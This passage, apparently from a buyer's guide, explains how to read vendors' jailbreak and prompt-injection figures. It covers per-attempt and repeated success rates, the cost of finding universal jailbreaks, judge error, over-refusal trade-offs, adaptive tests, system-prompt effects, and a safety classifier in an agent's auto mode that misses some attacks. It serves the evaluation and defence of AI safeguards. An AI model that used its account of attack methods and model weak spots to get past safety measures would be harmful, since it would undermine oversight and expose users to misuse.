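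This claim specifies the component, the radius, the complete model and the harmful outcome. The figure for unaltered pictures separates the effect of the attack from requests that would have succeeded without it, and the figure for the ordinary encoder shows that the attack was strong enough to succeed. A buyer would still need separate results for text, legible pictures and larger changes. The 71% could appear beside the claim to describe the encoder, but it couldn't replace any of the other figures.

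## Which jailbreak figures to ask for and how they are computed

A buyer who has set aside an image-robustness score can request measures of jailbreak resistance instead. There are several, and a product can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate per attempt | How often does a single try get past the safeguards? |
| Success within k attempts | How likely is someone who tries k times to succeed at least once? |
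| Cost or expert hours to a reliable jailbreak | What must an attacker spend to find a method that keeps working? |
| Severity | How much could the attacker do with what the model gave away? |
| Refusal of harmless requests | What do the safeguards cost ordinary users? |

### Attack success rate and the starting level

Public jailbreak tests in their present form date from 2024. HarmBench, which also produced R2D2, supplied 510 harmful behaviours to test. Niloy and Rahaman (2026) report in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* that it covered 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences. JailbreakBench, from the same year, was modelled on RobustBench and designed to make jailbreak results reproducible.

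Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, built MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark around a comparison of plain and disguised requests. The same automated judges score both rounds, and the headline figure is:

```
resilience gap = safe rate without attack − safe rate under attack
```

The benchmark reports the resilience gap, which is the drop in a model's safe rate under attack, for each type of hazard and overall. A vendor that quotes this gap should also give the safe rates with and without attack, because the gap alone can mislead. A model that falls from 99% to 94% has a gap of 5 points and one that falls from 60% to 58% has a gap of 2, but almost any buyer should prefer the first model.

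It should also name the version. Version 0.5, a draft from October 2025, tested only models with downloadable weights and reported the results without naming the models, so its published results can't support a claim about a named product. Academics and staff from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Qualcomm helped write it. In February, MLCommons (2026) published a classification of attacks and a testing method, and stated that this was not a benchmark release. The test by Maple and colleagues used version 1.0, again on models with downloadable weights.

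### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The judge misses some real jailbreaks and flags some responses that gave the attacker nothing useful. Let t be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Then:

```
flagged share = t·s + (1 − t)·f

t = ( flagged share − f ) / ( s − f )
```

If a judge flags 5% of responses, catches 80% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flags 3% of failed attempts, the true success rate is (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 2.6%. Among 1,000 responses, about 26 are successful jailbreaks. The judge catches 21 of them and wrongly flags 29 other responses, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

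At such low rates, a small change in the judge's error rate changes the corrected rate a lot. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of failures instead of 3%, the true rate is 3.8%, and if it wrongly flags 4%, the true rate is 1.3%. Telling these cases apart takes a lot of human labelling. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked the judge used in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, against 600 human-labelled responses and estimated that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures (95% interval 1.1% to 4.4%). A vendor with a low success rate would do better to have people read every flagged response, to remove the false alarms, and a sample of the rest, to estimate how many jailbreaks the judge missed.

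Judges differ widely in how many jailbreaks they miss. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges on 596 human-labelled responses from HarmBench's set for validating judges. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the jailbreaks, while three chat models used as judges caught 6% to 65%. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful answer reversed the chat models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases.

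A judge's error rates also don't carry over from one product to another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' accuracy depended on the combination of model and attack, and that many judges did little better than guessing on some models. The human-labeled responses should therefore come from the vendor's own product under the attacks used in its test.

The vendor also has to choose whether its judge should prioritize avoiding missed jailbreaks or false alarms. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* compares six judges, one of which missed 74% of jailbreaks while another wrongly flagged 23% of failed attacks, and chooses the one with the fewest false alarms. That choice is cautious for researchers who want to avoid exaggerating an attack, but it favors a vendor because missed jailbreaks make the product look safer. Goel and colleagues instead tuned their judges to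 let few unsafe responses pass as safe.

### When the judge changes the ranking

Judge errors affect some models more than others, which makes them matter more to a buyer comparing products. Niloy and Rahaman sent 250 prompts to each of seven small open models in November 2026 and scored the responses with two judges. One counted a response as a success unless it was very short or contained a phrase from a list of refusals. The other was a language model that counted responses as successes if their content was fully or partly harmful.

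| Model | Refusal-phrase judge | Content judge | Content judge, fully harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Llama 3.1 8B was the worst of the seven models under one judge and the second best under the other. Much of the difference arose because the first judge's refusal list contained only straight apostrophes. It therefore counted at least 49 refusals with curly apostrophes as jailbreaks, nearly half of the 102 it recorded for the model. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet checked either judge against human labels, so the table shows that the ranking depends on the judge but not which ranking is right.

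Changing the judge has also reversed the ranking of two commercial models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that, under a rule-based judge, succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. A buyer can't rank two vendors by the rates they publish unless both used the same judge, requests and attacks.

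### Success within k attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If every attempt succeeds independently with the same chance p, the chance of at least one jailbreak in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The same formula applies to resubmitting a picture to a randomised image defence.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the single-attempt figure for many current models. For one of its benchmarks, the company sends jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons, and it keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. In November 2026, it reported a 1.4% chance of a break per attempt for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The formula turns these into:

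| Attempts | At 1.4% each | At 5.7% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 44% |
| 50 | 51% | 95% |
| 200 | 94% | over 99.9% |

A fourfold difference at one attempt shrinks to less than twofold at 50 attempts and almost disappears at 200. But the figures below the first row are calculated by assuming that attempts are independent, and real attempts aren't.

One reason is that some requests and attacks are much more likely to succeed than others. Suppose a model's 1.4% average comes from 2% of requests that succeed 70% of the time, while the other 98% never succeed. An attacker who repeats one randomly chosen request 50 times succeeds about 2% of the time, whereas the formula gives 51%. The formula overstates the average success rate from repetition whenever the chance of success varies between requests but stays fixed for each one. It also overstates the success rate if account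 monitoring leads the provider to ban the attacker before the fiftieth try.

For a skilled attacker, the formula may instead give too low a figure. Someone who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, so the chance of success rises over successive attempts. They can also concentrate on the attacks that work best, while the published average includes many that rarely work.

Results from Gray Swan's Arena, a public contest in which people try to break anonymous models, suggest that skill matters a lot. In one set of 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 of 4,508 participants ever broke a model. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, about eleven attempts per person would have produced that many successful participants, yet the average participant made more than 1,200. Many people may have given up after a few messages, which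 would explain part of the gap. But the successful participants averaged 133 successes each, so an overall rate describes neither them nor beginners well.

The definition of an attempt also varies. In the Arena, an attempt is one user message, whereas Gray Swan's chemical benchmark includes multi-message attacks. In the Arena's November 2026 challenge, break rates ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt across 24 models. These rates aren't comparable with the benchmark's 1.4% and 5.7%.

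Gray Swan has paid contestants over $1 million in prizes, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports another $300,000 for the relaunched Arena. The firm also sells security services, so it could be rating its own customers' models. Buyers can read its independence policy before relying on the results.

A vendor can avoid the independence assumption by measuring repetition directly. If it makes n attempts on a request and c of them succeed, the chance that k attempts chosen at random from the n include a success is:

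```
1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one success in ten attempts, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. The vendor calculates this for each request and then averages the results, which accounts for differences between requests. The result applies only to an attacker who doesn't learn between attempts.

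Timm and colleagues measured the simplest case, in which someone repeats a harmful request without any jailbreak. They sent each of 360 requests ten times and counted the requests that a model complied with at least once. The count was 15 for Grok 4.5, one each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for Claude Fable 5.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 3% of failed attempts as successes and its errors are independent, it has a 78% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 failed attempts. Before a vendor reports success within 50 attempts, a person should confirm at least one success for each request the vendor counts as jailbroken.

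### Cost and expert hours

A serious attacker wants a jailbreak that keeps working on new requests. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and they estimate what it costs to find one.

They started from 67 known techniques and combined them in 1,000 random ways, plus 500 ways chosen by an experienced tester. Each combination first faced eight requests per domain. Those that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half went on to the full set of 72. These are the results from July 2026:

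| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so a buyer should look for results on the version used in the product. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the combinations the expert chose were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones, so the price of a random search overstates what an expert would pay.

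The average cost divides the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found. But an attacker may need only one, and a long list of successes may consist of variations on a single trick. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which is roughly:

```
cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination
       × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates
```

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each attempt costs 2 cents. Every combination gets 8 attempts, and the 10% that look promising get 95 more, for an average of 17.5 attempts per combination. If one combination in 50 is universal, the expected cost of finding one is 0.02 × 17.5 × 50, or $17.50. If the successes overlap so much that the correction is 2, the cost doubles to $35, because there are fewer distinct ideas for the attacker to find.

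By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak. The figure depends heavily on the formula. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, while the full report's estimate is $206. The $24 appears to be the simple average. A vendor that quotes a cost to jailbreak should say how it calculated it.

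The $14,000 figures are lower bounds. When none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share that would work could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. More than 100 million valid combinations exist, so there could be about 300,000 universal jailbreaks among them. The full report gives the same bound, $14,200, for every model and domain in which the search found nothing. This bound reflects the size of the search and can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger.

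The judge also makes these results look better than they are, because it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks in the human-labelled sample and 33% of those in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would be flagged on only about 67% of them, which is below the 75% threshold. The missed jailbreaks may be mostly borderline answers, and the method did find ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding none on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence than it looks.

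All the prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would spend. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and these can be stronger.

An alternative is to measure how long experts take to jailbreak the model, which accounts for human attackers adapting their methods. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak a model for some kinds of harmful content and five hours for biological misuse. Over six months, the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours, though the testers eventually broke every system. The time depends on the testers, so a vendor should describe their experience and access, and what counted as a successful jailbreak.

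### Severity

All the measures so far count successes without distinguishing a vague hint from a working plan. In Niloy and Rahaman's results, the average success rate across the seven models is 29.1% if partly harmful answers count and 2.6% if only fully harmful ones do, and a vendor could honestly publish either figure.

A detailed answer may still be wrong. Timm and colleagues required responses to be specific and relevant, but did not directly test whether the information was accurate or how much it would help an attacker. For dangerous subjects, a buyer should ask whether specialists reviewed the responses counted as successful.

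In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a common scale for grading jailbreaks, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). The scale resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. It grades a jailbreak on how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works, and how easy it is to use. Anthropic had earlier published a draft severity framework that it was developing with outside partners.

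A shared scale would let a buyer ask how many jailbreaks of each grade a vendor knows about and how many remain unfixed. But the Forum's members would be grading failures of their own products, so it matters who assigns the grade. A short list of known jailbreaks may also mean that few people reported any. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies what they have found.

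### Refusal of harmless requests

Every jailbreak figure needs a companion figure for harmless requests, measured on the same version with the same filters on. Otherwise a vendor could test security with strict settings and usefulness with loose ones.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers into one score, the Safety Index. The score is a weighted mean that gives more weight to refusals. It draws on five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques. The index covered 56 models when it launched on December 1, 2026.

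A combined score can hide very different products. Suppose that refusals count twice as much as answers:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 99% | 70% | 89.3% |
| Product B | 88% | 92% | 89.3% |

Product A refuses nearly a third of the harmless requests, and Product B complies with twelve times as many harmful requests as Product A does, so a buyer needs to see the two rates separately.

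For the index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may include filters, but runs open models locally without safety classifiers. An open model's score may therefore understate the safety of a vendor's product that adds filters to it. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, not matters of judgement such as bias. Artificial Analysis developed the accompanying list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both release AI models, and with support from other companies, including Gray Swan.

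The choice of harmless requests also matters. Much of the research on adversarial training uses XSTest, which combines harmless requests that sound dangerous with requests that are actually unsafe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page now marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. A buyer should ask for a test on difficult harmless requests from its own field and for the refusal rate on a sample of ordinary traffic.

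The refusal rate for harmless messages has to be very low because they far outnumber harmful ones. If a service receives 100,000 messages a day and ten are harmful, a stricter filter that stops four more harmful messages but refuses another 0.5% of the harmless ones would turn away about 500 more legitimate messages a day. That could be a good trade if the four harmful messages concern weapons, but a poor one if they concern crude jokes.

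### Which figure suits which purchase

| Purchase | Figures to put first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help desk for a shop | Success per attempt with known jailbreaks; refusals in ordinary traffic | Most misuse is casual, and a refused customer costs money. |
| Chat service open to the public | Success within k attempts, with the product's real account limits | Anonymous users can keep trying and share what works. |
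| Model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks | Cost or expert hours to a universal jailbreak; severity | One reliable method in the wrong hands could do great harm. |
| Assistant for medical or security professionals | Refusal of harmless specialist requests; severity | Legitimate questions often sound dangerous. |
| Choice between two suppliers | Safe rates with and without attack, from one tester using one judge | Figures from different tests may reverse the order. |

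The buyer should set k in the second row to the number of attempts a user could make before the provider would notice and act. If the provider suspends an account after 20 blocked requests, k should be at least 20, and higher if opening a new account is easy.

Governments could also require models to meet FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards in procurement, as FAR.AI suggests. The standard, published with FAR.AI's leaderboard, sets out common jailbreaks that a frontier model should resist. Failing it is strong evidence of weak safeguards, because other developers already use defences that stop these attacks. FAR.AI describes the standard as a floor, and passing it doesn't certify a model as secure.

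A vendor that builds on another company's model can use these public results to justify its choice of supplier. It still needs its own figures for the finished product, because its instructions to the model, its filters and any further training can raise or lower the jailbreak success rate.

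## How to check a jailbreak figure

A low attack success rate can come from strong safeguards or from a weak test, just as gradient masking can give an image classifier a high robust accuracy that a better attack would lower. Both figures measure only the attacks that were tried, so, judging errors aside, an attack success rate is a lower bound on how often the best possible attacker would succeed. A reviewer should first check what kind of test was run, because a large and careful sample is of little use if nobody tried to beat these particular safeguards.

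### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test sends the same list of jailbreak prompts to every product. In an adaptive test, attackers study the safeguards and change their approach until something works or their budget runs out. Fixed tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but a developer can train a model to refuse the listed prompts, or build a filter that recognises them, without stopping new jailbreaks.

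In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had reported near-zero attack success rates, but the adaptive attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. The researchers add that defences with near-zero rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. So if a vendor reports a zero attack success rate on a public list of prompts, the buyer should ask who has tried to get past the safeguards in other ways.

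Nasr and colleagues allowed large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how much effort it took, so the 90% does not predict results for an ordinary product. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

In a contest with more than 500 participants, at least one person succeeded on every test in a subset, while an automated search succeeded on 69% of the same tests. A vendor that used only automated attacks may therefore have missed weaknesses that people would find.

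Vendors can use the word "adaptive" in a weaker sense, for a standard program that rewrites its prompt whenever the model refuses. Such a program reacts to the replies, but nobody has tuned it to the safeguards. Even this makes a large difference. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, put 7,826 harmful requests to several Anthropic models and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed:

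| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Six fixed disguises, share of attempts | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Reactive search, share of requests | 8.52% | 5.02% |

The two rows count different things, but that explains little of the gap. The fixed disguises succeeded 17 times on Fable 5. Even if each success was on a different request, they worked on only 0.2% of the requests, while the search worked on about 5%. A vendor could truthfully publish the 0.04% figure without mentioning the 5.02%.

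### Averages and weak spots

An average over many attacks can hide one that usually works. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 published attacks on ten models, using the same requests and judge throughout. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had an average attack success rate of 9.13%. Fifteen of the attacks never succeeded against it, but one succeeded on 82% of requests and another on 51%.

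By AutoAttack's worst-case count, this model's rate would be at least 82% across the 30 attacks.

The average also depends on which attacks it includes. The 30 rates add up to about 274 percentage points. Leaving out the two most successful attacks would lower the average to 5.0%, and adding ten outdated attacks that never work would lower it to 6.8%. Neither change would make the model safer. A vendor that quotes an average should publish the list of attacks and the result for each one.

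Testing with one attack can't replace testing with the whole list, because an attack's success rate can vary widely between models. One of the 30 attacks succeeded on every request to Qwen3-14B and on 94% of requests to GPT-5.1, but on none to GPT-OSS-120B. The work of adding new attacks is not a good excuse for using an old list, since Fang and colleagues built software that turned a published attack into a working test in 28 minutes on average.

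Averages over different kinds of request have the same problem. The next table pools two of Franco's attack types, the reactive search and a single persuasive rewording:

| Model | All requests | A weak category |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | 26.7% (phishing and ransomware) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.72% | 21.7% (misinformation) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | 45.6% (psychological manipulation) |

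Fable 5 had the lowest overall rate of the three but the highest on misinformation, so a news publisher might reasonably rank them differently from a bank. The figures for single categories are less certain than the averages, because some categories had as few as 28 requests. There were also 55 categories, and the worst of 55 results usually looks somewhat worse than it is. A buyer who cares about one category should ask for a larger test of it.

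### The conditions of use

Testers usually attack a model in its default state, but a customer's product gives it a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept each attack unchanged and varied only the system prompt. The prompts, which were unrelated to safety, gave the model a personality or an everyday role such as translator or maths teacher.

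One of the personality prompts raised an attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58%, or from 1 to 29 out of 50 requests. The success rate of a different attack on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2%. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personality prompts raised the success rate above the default. With everyday roles, a default success rate of 14% changed to between 4% and 64%.

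Harmful requests without a jailbreak never succeeded under any of these system prompts, so a customer who changed the prompt and tried a few such requests would not have noticed a difference.

Park and colleagues propose a measure of how stable a model's resistance is:

```
stability = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the success rates)
```

For Llama 2 7B, the six success rates under one attack were 2%, 14%, 58%, 16%, 10% and 44%. Their standard deviation is 20 percentage points, or 0.2, so the stability is 0.6. A model can have high stability and still be insecure. Vicuna 7B scored 0.977 because the attack succeeded 94% to 98% of the time whatever the system prompt. A buyer would learn more from the highest success rate across the system prompts its product will use.

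The seven models in this study are all open and fairly old, and personality prompts are an artificial way to vary the context, so the effect may be smaller on current products. A vendor can check this by repeating its test with the customer's actual system prompt.

Technical settings can also change the result. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) tested one attack on Llama 3.1 8B under several reasonable set-ups that differed in details such as the message template and the precision of the model's numbers. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% without the system prompt.

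Attack success also depends on what the assistant can do, as results on prompt injection show. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A vendor that sells an assistant for graphical interfaces therefore can't rely on the coding result.

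### Newer versions

A jailbreak figure applies to the version the vendor tested, and the next version may be weaker. On the two attack types Franco ran against both models, the success rate was 2.72% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% for its successor, Fable 5.1. Most of the increase came from the single persuasive rewording, whose success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%.

Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, and considers the direction of the change reliable but not its size. Empty responses also complicate the comparison, because Fable 5 returned no text to 44% of the attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a reply, the search succeeded at fairly similar rates (9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1), but the persuasive rewording succeeded far more often on the newer model (9.5%, compared with 0.7% on Fable 5).

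Anthropic's own tests give some support to the direction. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models", though the safety instructions in Anthropic's chat system prompt improved its behaviour.

Other results improved in the same release. In Franco's test, the search succeeded on 5.5% of child-safety requests to Fable 5.1, down from 10.2% for Fable 5. Anthropic also calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. A vendor's statement that the new version is "more secure" could therefore be true of only some tests.

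Moving to a newer model from a different product line can also raise the risk. In a browser test without safeguards, Anthropic measured a prompt injection success rate of 3.70% against Claude Opus 5, compared with 31.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. But the rate against the earlier Sonnet 5 was 0.93%, so a customer who switched from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5 would have lost some protection against these attacks.

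### Sample size and the rule of three

Public sets of harmful requests usually contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and researchers often use fewer. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Comparisons between products are even less certain. Even with 500 requests each, the difference between success rates of 5% and 8% is just short of statistically significant at the usual 95% level. These calculations also assume that real requests resemble the ones in the test, so the true uncertainty is larger.

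A result of zero needs its own calculation, because the usual margin-of-error formula gives a margin of zero. The upper bound is the success rate p at which n independent attempts would all fail only 5% of the time:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could still be about 3%. To support a claim that fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a vendor needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a success. The interval that Beyer and colleagues use gives a slightly more cautious bound, about 3.7/n, because it splits the 5% error probability between its two ends.

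### A zero for Claude Code's auto mode

How much a success rate shows depends on which attempts count as independent, as a prompt-injection test from 2026 illustrates. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones so that the user doesn't have to approve every step. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, a success rate of 0.00%.

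If the 720 runs were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound for each model at about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are likely to turn out alike, since they repeat the same attack. If the repeats added no information at all, the sample would be 72 and the bound about 4%. The cases in between depend on ρ, the correlation between runs of the same scenario:

```
effective sample = 720 / (1 + 9ρ)
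```

If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample is about 131 and the bound is 2.3%. Nobody can estimate ρ from these results because every run ended the same way, so a cautious buyer should use a bound of 4%.

Both bounds hold only for attacks like those in the test, which were not adaptive. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Opus 4.7. They rarely worked on the newer Claude models even without auto mode or other added safeguards. Anthropic reports an average success rate of 0.09% in that setting, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much protection auto mode adds, because there were almost no successful attacks for it to stop. The attacks worked more often against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 5.83% succeeded in a comparable mode of OpenAI's programming agent.

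Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger ran a targeted test against Opus 5 in auto mode and succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs, in three sets of five.

With only five runs, three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even 15% is well above the 4% bound, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference between the two tests. More likely, they measured different things. Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that Rehberger's attack was not a classic prompt injection, so it doesn't contradict the 0.00%. The distinction matters little to a customer whose computer an attacker takes over, and Rehberger and Willison both recommend running such agents in an isolated environment.

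Anthropic also published worse results in the same announcement and wrote that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built attacks specifically to find the classifier's failures. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. A buyer who saw only the 0.00% would think much better of auto mode than one who saw both results.

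### What fixed tests are good for

Adaptive tests depend on the attackers' skill and persistence, so results from two such tests are hard to compare. A fixed test is better for checking whether a new version of a model has become weaker, provided the requests, attack prompts, judge and settings stay the same.

Using the same requests also makes it easier to detect a difference with a small sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor tests two versions on the same 500 prompts, and the old version fails on 20 and the new one on 30. If each version had been tested on a separate sample of prompts, the difference could easily be chance. But if both versions fail on 18 of the same prompts, then the old version alone fails on 2 and the new one alone on 12. If the versions were equally strong, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1.3% of the time, so the vendor has good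 reason to suspect that the new version is weaker.

Small tests can also reveal large effects. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that 50 requests have been enough to show that an attack works very well, and that small sets let researchers with little money try more ideas. The rise from 1 to 29 successes in Park's 50-request study is far too large to be chance.

Apollo's work on auto mode included this kind of before-and-after test. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo retested it on a set of attacks Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. An overall miss rate would not have shown those new failures.

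A better score on a public test may only mean that the developer has blocked those prompts, but if the score drops and the test hasn't changed, that is good evidence that something has gone wrong. Fixed test sets also become outdated as attackers find new methods. Fang and colleagues propose releasing new attacks in numbered versions and keeping the old ones as regression tests, so that a vendor can test against current attacks and still compare its product with last year's.

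## How to work through a vendor's disclosure

The law will soon require some vendors to disclose test results, and the leading AI developers already publish some voluntarily. These results are unlikely to establish whether a particular product resists jailbreaks, so a buyer still has to question the vendor and judge the replies.

### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, decides on loans, or serves as a safety component in products like medical devices. A shop's chatbot usually isn't high-risk, so its vendor may never have to meet those requirements.

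Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout its life. The instructions for use must declare its accuracy and the metrics used. The European Commission's *Article 13* adds other items to those instructions, including:

- the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that the buyer can expect
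- known or foreseeable circumstances that could change those levels
- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse
- any changes to the system that the provider had already planned at its first conformity assessment
- maintenance needs, including software updates

Neither article mentions PGD, AutoAttack or jailbreak tests. Article 15 does mention adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". For a high-risk image classifier, an AutoAttack score on suitable images would be relevant evidence.

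The articles apply less clearly to jailbreaks. Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's use or outputs. That describes prompt injection well, but the person attempting a jailbreak is often a customer with a valid account. Article 13's wording on foreseeable misuse seems to fit better, though it covers only misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

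These duties don't apply yet because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, such as medical devices. A vendor that expects to sell a high-risk system in December 2027 should already be planning these tests, so a buyer can reasonably ask for a draft of the instructions now.

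The Act also leaves the choice of test open. Article 15 tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026), by two security researchers at Cisco, notes that Article 15 and NIST's risk-management frameworks call for adversarial testing without specifying whether the attacker gets a single message or a whole conversation. A vendor that claims to meet a standard should therefore give the standard's number and edition, and the test results behind the claim.

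A robustness score for an image classifier can appear next to a legal label. AUTO-ART, a research tool by Talluri, runs more than 50 kinds of attack and maps its results to the AI Act and two other frameworks. Such a mapping is the toolmaker's interpretation of the law, and an AutoAttack score listed under "Article 15" still describes only the tested classifier.

### NIST's shared vocabulary

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (AI 100-2) gives buyers and vendors common terms for attacks. It lists adversarial examples under evasion attacks on predictive AI, such as classifiers, and jailbreaks under attacks on generative AI, such as chat models. A buyer can ask the vendor to classify each test by type of system, attacker's goal and attacker's access. An image score will then fall in a different part of the taxonomy from the jailbreak claim it is meant to support.

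The NIST AI 100-2 taxonomy describes attacks and defences but sets no pass mark. A vendor that claims to be "aligned with NIST AI 100-2" is therefore describing its terms or methods, and the buyer still needs the test results.

### What frontier developers disclose

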